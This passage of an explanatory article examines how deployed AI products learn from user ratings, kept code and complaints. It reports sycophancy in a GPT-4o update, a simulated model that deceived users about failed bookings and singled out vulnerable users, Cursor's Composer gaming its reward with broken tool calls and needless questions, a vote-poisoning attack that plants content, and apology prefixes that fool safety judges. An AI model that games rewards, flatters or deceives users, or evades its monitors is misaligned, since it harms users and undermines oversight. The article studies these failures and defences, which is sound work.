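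OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and tried a handful of the best on live users. Staff called the standout HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. It also did generally well on OpenAI's fixed test sets. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published model guidelines discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

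The people who tried HH by hand were less happy with it. A member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but says that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees, however, remember a Slack channel that the team created to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go by the favourable numbers rather than these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

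The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. More worryingly, OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided the update wasn't acceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

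The previous version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised "the last couple of" updates for this. OpenAI kept the March version anyway because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The live test failed partly because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's live tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If training has made a model better at earning thumbs-up, a higher thumbs-up rate shows that the training worked but is weak evidence that users are better off. The hands-on testers were judging something else, so their unease was more useful evidence than its informality suggested.

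It is harder to say how much of the problem the thumbs reward caused. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams blamed training for giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But OpenAI released several changes together and hasn't described a test that removed only the thumbs reward. The episode is strong evidence that rewarding approval can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but weak evidence about how large an effect any given weight will have.

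OpenAI afterwards decided that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, could block a launch even when live tests looked good. It started adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to comment on new versions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help when users come to regret an answer, but not when they remain convinced by bad advice, because they will still be satisfied with it.

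The commercial pressure continued after the rollback. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts judged safer. Some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### What Claude's users rated highly

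OpenAI's account doesn't include how users rated the conversations most likely to harm them. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic looked at such ratings directly in *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026. They studied what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

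A single transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or does next, so the team mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. A conversation has severe potential for reality distortion if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact. Value judgment distortion can arise when a user relies on the assistant to decide who is a good person, and action distortion can arise when a user sends messages to a partner exactly as the assistant wrote them.

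The team analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those with no plausible risk, such as routine coding, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Anthropic gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for severe value judgment distortion potential and 1 in 6,000 for severe action distortion potential.

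These averages hide large differences between subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development. Reality distortion most often came from the assistant agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely from the assistant making things up.

The rates are approximate. The classifier's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level can mean rating a moderate case as severe.

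The ratings came from a separate set of 563,612 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This was true for all three kinds of distortion, and the pattern held across subjects. The paper shows the rate for each kind in a bar chart but doesn't give the exact numbers.

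The results were mixed when the conversation contained signs that the distortion had actually happened, which the paper calls actualized disempowerment.

| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-up rate where there was potential | Thumbs-up rate where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above 79.8% | Above 79.8% |
| Value judgment | Above 79.8% | Well below 79.8% |
| Action | Above 79.8% | Well below 79.8% |

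In the main sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs of actualized reality distortion and 0.018% showed signs of actualized action distortion. The team found no actualized value judgment distortion in that sample, so the low rating for that type of distortion comes only from the separate set of rated conversations.

The contrast in the last column partly results from how the team identified these cases. A typical sign of action distortion was a user who came back to say "I regretted it instantly", and people who write that are unlikely to press thumbs-up. For reality distortion, a typical sign was a message like "you've opened my eyes", which is close to a compliment. Someone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again wouldn't appear in either group. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that people can give a high rating to a conversation that has misled them,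 and may give a low one if they discover the damage and return to report it.

The higher ratings for potential distortion don't prove that people prefer harmful answers. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Some behaviour that counts as disempowering also looks harmless. In one example from the paper, a tired user who hasn't eaten asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop work and get some food. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. Only the first counts as supporting disempowerment, though many people would reasonably prefer it.

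That example comes from a test of a preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. Across 360 artificial conversations that the team had chosen to tempt the assistant into disempowering answers, picking the answers the model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. A broader reward thus seems not to encourage such answers as strongly as raw thumbs ratings might, but it doesn't correct the problem either.

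### An earlier warning from simulated users

In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained a model on user approval, with language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who marked some conversations as especially good or bad. The team trained the model on those marks with KTO, a method that learns from individually rated answers rather than pairs, and used the new version in the next round.

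They tried this in four settings where they expected trouble.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Apparent success, because the user couldn't see the booking tool fail | Claim that the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
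| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after trying it | Play down the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew worse with training. In the therapy setting, however, it was unrealistic to assume that every user would reward bad advice, so the team ran versions in which most simulated users rewarded good advice and only a small group rewarded encouragement. Background details about each user hinted at which group they belonged to.

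Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice. The same happened when the background details didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the details that triggered the harmful behaviour.

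Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the first, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. The model's scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

The other remedy was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example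 by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The model still had an incentive to avoid complaints about failed bookings, and a user who gave up on the trip wouldn't complain.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. The team designed the settings to contain feedback a model could exploit, and called the setup for risky actions unrealistic. The main model was small even by 2024 standards, although tests on Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also showed a significant rise in harmful behaviour.

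Real ratings are also much scarcer than simulated feedback can be. If 2% of the invented company's users were vulnerable in this way and, like everyone else, rated one conversation in a hundred, they would supply about 200 of the day's 10,000 ratings. Nobody has shown whether training on live feedback would pick up a pattern found in so small a share of the ratings.

Later evidence from real products confirms parts of the warning. The GPT-4o update showed that a reward based on thumbs ratings could contribute to sycophancy outside a simulation, even with a large company's safety training and release tests. The Claude ratings showed that real users approve of some conversations that mislead them. About 1 in 300 Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and potential distortion was more common in those. Real conversations could therefore contain cues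 like the ones the model used in the simulation.

Neither case shows a model learning from live ratings to single out vulnerable people. The GPT-4o update flattered so many people that the public noticed within two days. If a model behaved badly with only 2% of users, far fewer people would complain, and others who tried the same question would probably get a sensible answer.

### Does a thumbs-down still mean something?

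A company may still be able to trust negative ratings even if positive ones are unreliable. OpenAI defended its use of the signal by saying that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Some evidence supports this. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other things, in the two days before it withdrew the GPT-4o update, and Claude's users gave more thumbs-down than usual to conversations in which they regretted acting on its advice.

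For harm that users don't notice, however, a thumbs-down can be a sign that a conversation is less likely to be harmful. If 10,000 rated conversations had the same overall result as Claude's, about 2,020 would have a thumbs-down. If 500 of the 10,000 could distort someone's beliefs, and 85% of those 500 got a thumbs-up, only 75 of them would have a thumbs-down. The 500 and the 85% are invented, but the 85% follows the direction that Sharma and colleagues found. Conversations that could distort beliefs would then make up 3.7% of those with a thumbs-down, compared with 5% of the whole set. Staff who read only the conversations that users disliked would find this kind of harm less often than staff who read at random.

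People who notice sycophancy don't necessarily object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions of the behaviour in ChatGPT. About 9.5% expressed serious concern, for example that it could validate harmful thoughts, and about 10% were positive, including some from people who felt that the support had helped them. People who post about sycophancy aren't typical users, but the similar shares make it doubtful that users who recognise flattery would reliably give it a thumbs-down.

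Users can also give the right answer a thumbs-down. In the experiment by Naveed and Fain, people were less satisfied with the version that had been best at defending correct answers. In the booking simulation, users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant admitted that the tool had returned an error. The fault was in the tool, but training discouraged the assistant from telling the user about it.

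## What users do next, and what they report

Users also show what they think of an output without rating it. A developer may delete the code an assistant has just written, or leave it in place and start on the next feature. This behaviour covers far more of the traffic than ratings do, because almost everyone who gets an output does something with it. Meta used the same idea when it predicted whether people would continue a conversation. The signal is clearest in coding tools, because the company can check later whether the code is still there.

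### How Cursor learns from accepted code

Cursor's Tab feature suggests the next edit while a developer types, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The developer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion, or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

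0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and show nothing otherwise. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same amount of typing, that is about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit to developers was fewer interruptions.

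The company still has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A developer who spends longer than that checking a suggestion for mistakes would be counted as rejecting it.

In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, its agent, which can search a project, edit several files and run commands. Each five-hour cycle starts with billions of tokens (word fragments) from people's use of the current version. Cursor then retrains the model and releases the new version if tests show no significant decline. Users usually respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, so much of the feedback arrives while the same version is still running.

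*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor measures those responses when it tests changes to the software around the model. One measure, the Keep Rate, is the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. A language model also reads the user's next message and judges whether the user was satisfied, counting a request for the next feature as a good sign and a pasted error message as a bad one. Cursor tracks both kinds of response for Composer too, but hasn't published the formula that turns them into a reward.

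Jackson and colleagues report three changes from live comparisons of versions of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---:|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The post gives no sample sizes, starting rates or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how much the first two changes matter. The shorter wait could also explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction. All three metrics measure satisfaction or speed, not safety.

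The tests before release seem to leave the same gap. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the main one, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the company's own engineers and assesses code quality, efficiency and the agent's behaviour as well as correctness. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, following instructions, coping with interruptions, and answering a question without editing any code. None of the tests the report names is specifically about security.

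Behaviour also depends on who the user is. In a study of tens of thousands of its users, Cursor found that developers accept about 6% more of the agent's edits for each standard deviation increase in years of experience. Cursor reports that the most engaged 10% of users account for nearly two-thirds of all tokens. If training samples conversations in proportion to use, the reward mostly reflects the habits of that 10%.

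### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Composer reads files and runs commands by sending tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no negative reward.

Suppose, for illustration, that Composer fails a difficult kind of task four times in five, and that the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The average reward for a genuine attempt is then −0.6, so training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. Training neither rewards nor penalizes broken calls, but they become more likely because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures.

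The other loophole was harder to spot because it led Composer to ask clarifying questions, which is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. With a reward like the one in the Tab example, the model would still make any edit that users were likely enough to accept. But a quirk in Composer's reward meant the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues say that, left unchecked, the editing rate fell precipitously. They noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward until the rate was stable.

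Meta's assistant, by contrast, asked fewer follow-up questions after training on hearts. In both products, the reward changed how often the model asked questions but did not measure whether a question was needed.

### Do real users make cheating easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, including mistakes in how the company collects data and calculates rewards. But they argue that the model has a harder time getting away with it. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, which helps the company find the flaw that the model tried to exploit.

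In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment. Real projects avoid this problem. Simulated training also produced odd habits. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and, at one point, use only the terminal.

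The two loopholes only partly support the argument. People whose tasks ended in a broken tool call were probably annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance couldn't affect the reward. Cursor discovered the needless questions by watching a statistic separate from the reward. Users' objections help only if the company records them, and someone must think to track a separate statistic before it can help.

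Jackson and colleagues also make their claim conditional. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. That condition may nearly hold for code that crashes, but it is less likely to hold for a security flaw, which a satisfied user may never notice.

### Kept code can be insecure

Suppose a developer asks an agent to let customers download their invoices. The agent writes code that works but lets any customer open another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address. The developer tests it with one account, sees the right invoice and moves on. The edit counts as kept, and the developer's next message is cheerful.

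Whether maintainers merge a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) seems to be a poor guide to its security. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, ran an automated scanner on 675 security-related pull requests from coding agents. It found new weaknesses in 51 of the 354 that maintainers merged (14.4%) and in 29 of the 219 they rejected (13.2%). Maintainers often rejected pull requests for reasons other than security, such as inactivity or missing tests. The scanner can raise false alarms and miss real flaws, but if maintainers had been screening out the weaknesses it detects, the merged group should have had a clearly lower rate of them.

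*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) likewise found that a pull request's effect on vulnerabilities didn't influence its acceptance. This evidence is weaker because at least 93% of the requests from each agent caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities.

Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days to see whether anyone reverted (undid) them. He also searched the added code for "security smells", patterns such as a password written into the program.

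| Author of the code | Pull requests with a security smell | Merged pull requests reverted within 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cursor | 1.6% | 11.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Humans | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | 9.5% | 10.5% |

Claude Code's requests had a smell about six times as often as Cursor's, yet maintainers reverted Claude Code's slightly less often. Claude Code's smell rate comes from only 241 requests, which were also much larger than the others, and a smell isn't proof of a vulnerability. The data end in July 2025, so they describe older versions of the products. Across all five agents in the study, 2.9% of requests had a smell, a lower share than for humans. The results therefore show that the survival of AI-written code reveals little about its security, but not that such code is especially insecure.

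*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that developers review a shrinking share of agents' changes. It also reports that agents can write much less secure code when the surrounding code is insecure, so a flaw that a developer keeps today could lead to more flaws later. According to research cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), developers tend to trust AI tools' output too readily and to judge it safer than human-written code.

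Deleted code is ambiguous too. *Will It Survive?* (2026) treats a later change as neutral, because developers also rewrite sound code to add features or adapt it to new conditions. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that whether agents' code seems to last depends on how survival is measured. If a company changed how it tracks moved or renamed files, its Keep Rate might change even if the model did not.

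Some systems treat the code that remains after developers edit as the correct answer. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on what developers eventually left where the model had made a suggestion. A second language model trimmed this text to the part the developer had needed at the time. This gives the model a better answer to copy as well as a judgment of its own suggestion, and the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. But the paper describes the developer's version as "irrefutable ground truth", and if a developer leaves the invoice flaw in place, the model learns it as the right answer.

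A safety signal has to track whether a flaw remains in the code, as well as whether the code itself remains. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) runs automated analysis on code from AI tools, then checks whether the problems it found are still in the latest version of the file. A company could scan accepted edits this way and withhold the reward from those with a known weakness. The safety information would then come from the scanner, and the user's decision to keep the code would still measure satisfaction. The scanner might well miss the invoice flaw, because it has no general way to determine which customer should see which invoice. If someone discovers that flaw after 90 days, a system with a new checkpoint every five hours could have gone through about 430 versions.

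### When a user's mood gets worse

In a chat product there is often no code to inspect, but people show that something has gone wrong by repeating a question, contradicting the assistant or becoming upset. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations for such signs, using only conversations from users whose settings allowed it.

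Language-model judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, checked whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it, quoted the evidence, and grouped similar cases. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

One user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT confidently named a different earthquake, and when the user objected, it insisted there had been no recent earthquake in the area. Another user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether to remove cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote it to delete entire rows and offered no backup, and the user reported losing everything. The problem became clear only after the user ran the macro, so a judge given only the answer could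 easily have missed it.

The judges also found faults that users apparently hadn't noticed. But most of the published examples involve someone who complained or was visibly upset, and Sheahan doesn't say how common the unnoticed faults were. The search also starts only when something disturbs the user's mood. The woman who got the wrong answer about ibuprofen was relieved, so her conversation would not have stood out.

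Conversations in which mood worsens are a good place to look for violations because they are twice as likely to break a rule, but they may still contain only a small share of the total. OpenAI published only the ratio, so the rates in this example are invented. If mood worsened in 5% of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those broke a rule compared with 1% of the rest, those 5,000 conversations would include 100 violations and the other 95,000 would include 950. Searching only the first group would miss more than 90% of the violations, even if the judges made no mistakes.

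OpenAI used mood to choose which conversations to examine, not as a training target. Rewarding a model for keeping people cheerful would encourage flattery, just as rewarding it for thumbs-up would.

OpenAI also compared judges on a separate set of real and deliberately provoked conversations that human experts had labeled. Each judge rated the severity of any problem from 0 to 7. GPT-5 did better than o3, an earlier reasoning model, and o3 did better than the older o1. The stronger judges gave severity ratings closer to the experts' and had higher F1 scores, which fall when a judge misses problems or raises false alarms. Most of the gain came from missing fewer problems. Giving a judge more time to reason also helped, but less.

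Sheahan concludes that o1, released about a year earlier, wasn't capable enough for this kind of work. But the test set contained a larger share of problem conversations than ordinary traffic, so a judge that did well on it could still produce mostly false alarms in live use. As a further check, the judges compared conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. They identified differences that users had already complained about, such as GPT-5's cooler tone, without being prompted to look for them.

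### Report buttons, abuse forms and bug reports

A formal report takes more effort than a thumbs-down but can contain much more information. A report button beside an answer can send the company the conversation along with the complaint. An abuse form on a website can accept reports from people who have never used the product. A bug report can list the steps that led to a failure so staff can try to reproduce it. The person who lost the spreadsheet data, for example, could supply the original request, the macro and a description of the damage.

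Formal reports are probably even rarer than ratings, because filling in a form takes longer than pressing a button. Cursor doesn't say in its accounts of its live training how many users file reports or who they are. People can report only what they recognise as a problem, so reports probably come more often from those with relevant knowledge. A pharmacist who tried the warfarin question would be far more likely to report the answer than the woman who needed it.

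The invented company from earlier has a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful. If users notice the harm in 20 of those, and one in 20 of the people who notice files a report, the company gets one report of real harm a day. If users also report one in 10,000 of the harmless conversations, perhaps because of a refusal or a political disagreement, it gets about 100 more reports. An update that doubled the number of harmful conversations would raise the daily total from about 101 to 102, which nobody would notice. The company would therefore learn almost nothing about safety from counting reports, though a reviewer could learn a great deal by reading the one about warfarin.

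Reviewers need to sort user reports by content and urgency. They can merge duplicates, separate technical faults from harmful answers, and put anything that suggests immediate danger first. They can then repeat the reported request on the current checkpoint to see whether the problem still exists. A single safe answer doesn't prove that the problem is gone, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

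Cursor automates part of this work for tool errors, though it uses logs rather than user reports. According to Heule and Katz, it sorts expected errors by cause, such as a model mistake, a failure at an outside supplier or a cancellation by the user. It sends an alert when a type of error rises well above its normal rate for that tool and model, and treats every unknown error as a bug. Once a week, an agent searches the logs for new or growing problems and opens tickets for them. A similar baseline for each category could help with user reports, because ten reports about medicines may matter more than a hundred about tone.

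A confirmed report can become a new pre-release test or a rule for a safety filter. Kim and colleagues' system, for example, turns user reports into written rules. An unconfirmed report may be wrong, and if each one automatically lowered the reward, people could suppress accurate answers by reporting them.

### When the user wanted the harm

The man who found out where his former partner lived has no reason to report the assistant. His mood probably improved, and he may have asked for directions next. Ratings, behaviour and complaints all come from him, so adding more signals from him doesn't make the harm easier to see.

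Two of Sheahan's cases had potential victims outside the conversation, and the judges noticed both cases because of the user's distress. In one, ChatGPT gave a user increasingly forceful advice on how to make a girl cry, and the user's anxiety while waiting for her reply drew the judges' attention. In the other, a user wanted help rewriting emotional messages that asked someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT first advised against asking for money, then wrote a polished request. The judges flagged this conversation because the messages mentioned the user's own distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". They would have been less likely to notice a scammer who was calm and successful.

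The former partner, who never sees the conversation, can't easily provide the missing feedback. She could fill in an abuse form if she suspects that the man used an assistant, but the company would have to search private conversations for her name to confirm what happened. Customers have a similar problem when a flaw in AI-written code exposes their invoices. They would complain to the business that runs the website, which may not know that an agent wrote the code.

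### Planting content through votes

Some people send feedback to mislead the company. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied chatbots that learn from both helpful users and trolls. They tried to identify bad feedback either one message at a time or by looking at each user's messages together. The user-level methods worked best, because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly.

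A more recent study, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), tested whether an ordinary user could plant specific content in a model. The attacker can write prompts and vote on the answers, but can't edit the answers or touch the training system. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces the false or unsafe content the attacker wants, and upvotes the answer when it does. If the company trains on those votes, the content may later appear in answers to other people.

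In the main experiments, the team trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of which were malicious. They then tested the model by asking it to choose between a sound answer and the planted one, and by asking it an open question.

| Planted content | Chose the planted answer from two options | Produced it in answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% before training, 51% to 65% after | Little or no effect |
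| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Little or no effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% after | 60% |

The difference in the last column matters because users normally ask open questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that replacing something a model knows with a new claim is harder than making an existing behaviour more common. The model could already write the insecure code, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. With 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, the model began to repeat false facts in answer to open questions, but only 16% of the time.

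The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when given two options. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the malicious examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other subjects and so doesn't cancel them out. The invented company gets 10,000 ratings a day, so a small group could reach a similar proportion by casting 100 votes in an afternoon.

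Real products may be harder to influence. The simulated company trained on every vote, the ordinary feedback came from a public dataset, and the team didn't test any defences. The effect was also much weaker with a different training method, at 11% when the model had two options and 5% on open questions, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods' results as comparable. Their stronger warning is that a company that checked only general ability would probably have released the model, because its score on a general knowledge test barely changed after the attack.

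A company can reduce the risk by limiting how much any one account, or group of linked accounts, can affect training. It can look for bursts of votes on unusual subjects, and leave out conversations where users approved an answer that their own prompt had supplied. It can also compare the old and new checkpoints on open questions about the subjects that attracted those votes, and scan any code in the answers. Each of these checks can also catch honest people. At Cursor, where a tenth of users account for most of the activity, a strict limit on each account would discard much genuine feedback, and an attacker could get around it by opening more accounts.

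## Language models as judges

Ratings, edits and complaints all depend on a user who notices a problem and minds it. A judge, which is a language model that grades outputs, can flag a problem without that. For example, it can flag the conversation in which the man located his former partner, even if he was pleased with the result. Whether a judge measures satisfaction or safety depends on its instructions. Cursor's judge checks follow-up messages for signs of satisfaction, while OpenAI's judges check for broken rules.

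### From a conversation to a safety score

A safety judge works from a written policy that defines which outputs are unsafe. For the invented company, one rule might forbid helping a user locate someone who seems to be avoiding them. The company can put the policy and the conversation to grade in the prompt of a general-purpose model. It can also use a guard model, which is a model trained specifically for moderation.

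The company then has to decide how much of a conversation the judge sees. In one conversation that Sheahan describes, ChatGPT ended almost every message for eight turns with the same offer to continue, when it could have taken the next step. Each message alone was at most a minor fault. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to finish some work in the background, then admitted hours later that it couldn't work that way. The judge detected the problem because the statements contradicted each other. A judge that saw only the last answer would probably have missed both problems. To assess an agent, the judge also needs the tool calls and their results, or it could miss a failed booking.

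The judge can output a plain "safe" or "unsafe", a severity score such as OpenAI's 0 to 7, or a recommendation to approve, block or escalate. With a score, the company can change the threshold later without running the judge again. A score *s* on the 0-to-7 scale also converts easily to a reward, 1 − *s*/7, which is 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for the most severe. The answer about ibuprofen earns the full reward if the judge scores it 0.

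Conversations above the threshold go to staff or, if there are too many, to a second judge first. In the invented company, the first judge flags 10,089 conversations a day, of which only 90 are harmful. A slower, more capable judge could reread those. If it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, staff receive 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones, which they could manage to read in a day. This assumes that the second judge is no more likely than usual to make mistakes on the conversations that the first judge got wrong. The 10 harmful conversations that the first judge missed would still go unreviewed.

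### Nearly all the traffic, within minutes

Language-model judges are cheap enough to grade almost everything a deployed system does. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges on 3,300 short texts for less than $10 in total, or at most about 0.04 cents per verdict. At that price, the invented company could grade a day's million conversations for around $430 if they were as short as those texts. Having a large reasoning model read hours of an agent's work costs far more.

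A language model judge grades every conversation within minutes, in time for that night's training, so the company no longer has to guess what a missing rating means. But all the grades come from one judge, and if it misreads one kind of answer, it will probably do so in every conversation where that kind appears. Users make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

### Order and length

When a company uses a language model to compare two answers, their order can decide the winner. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models compare pairs of answers to general requests, once in each order. The models picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, and swapping the order reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs.

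Google's Gemma 2 gave conflicting verdicts 78.8% of the time when it judged the same two answers in both orders, which is more than random error can explain. If a judge picks answer A with the same probability *p* in either order, and makes each decision independently, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. A higher rate means that the order itself affects the choice.

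Safety judges have the same weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 models as judges of paired answers to prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. Swapping the order of the answers changed the win rate of one model's answers by up to 29 percentage points, although for two of the judges the change was no more than one point.

A company can run each comparison in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and, as Awuni and colleagues point out, discards any real preference the judge had in those pairs. A judge that grades one conversation at a time avoids the problem of order altogether.

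Length mattered much less than earlier studies suggested. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model rewrite answers to be longer without changing their meaning, and no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. When judges compared an answer directly with its longer version, most of those with a clear preference chose the shorter one. The earlier studies had found that judges favour long answers, but their longer answers could also contain more information.

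### Apologies and disclaimers

An apology at the start of an answer had a much larger effect. Assistants often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies and safe answers tend to occur together. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each answer with an otherwise identical copy that began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by 97 percentage points (the share of comparisons that copy won minus the share it lost). GPT-4o favoured it by 83 points, while Cohere's Command R favoured the copy without the apology by 49. In the more realistic comparisons between two different models' answers, an apology shifted win rates by at most 15 points.

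The judges that agreed best with human annotators weren't necessarily the hardest to mislead. If most of the safe answers in a test set begin with "I'm sorry", a judge that reacts only to those words will agree with people most of the time, but it will also rate a harmful answer as safe if it begins with an apology.

Zhou and colleagues tested that situation with more recent judges. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public collection of attacks on chatbots and placed fixed sentences before or after each unaltered reply. The table shows how often the added text changed a correct "unsafe" verdict to "safe". The last column shows how often the judge's verdict changed when it was given identical text again.

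| Judge | "I can't help with that" added in front | "For a university course" added in front | Changed its verdict on identical text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter instructions | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
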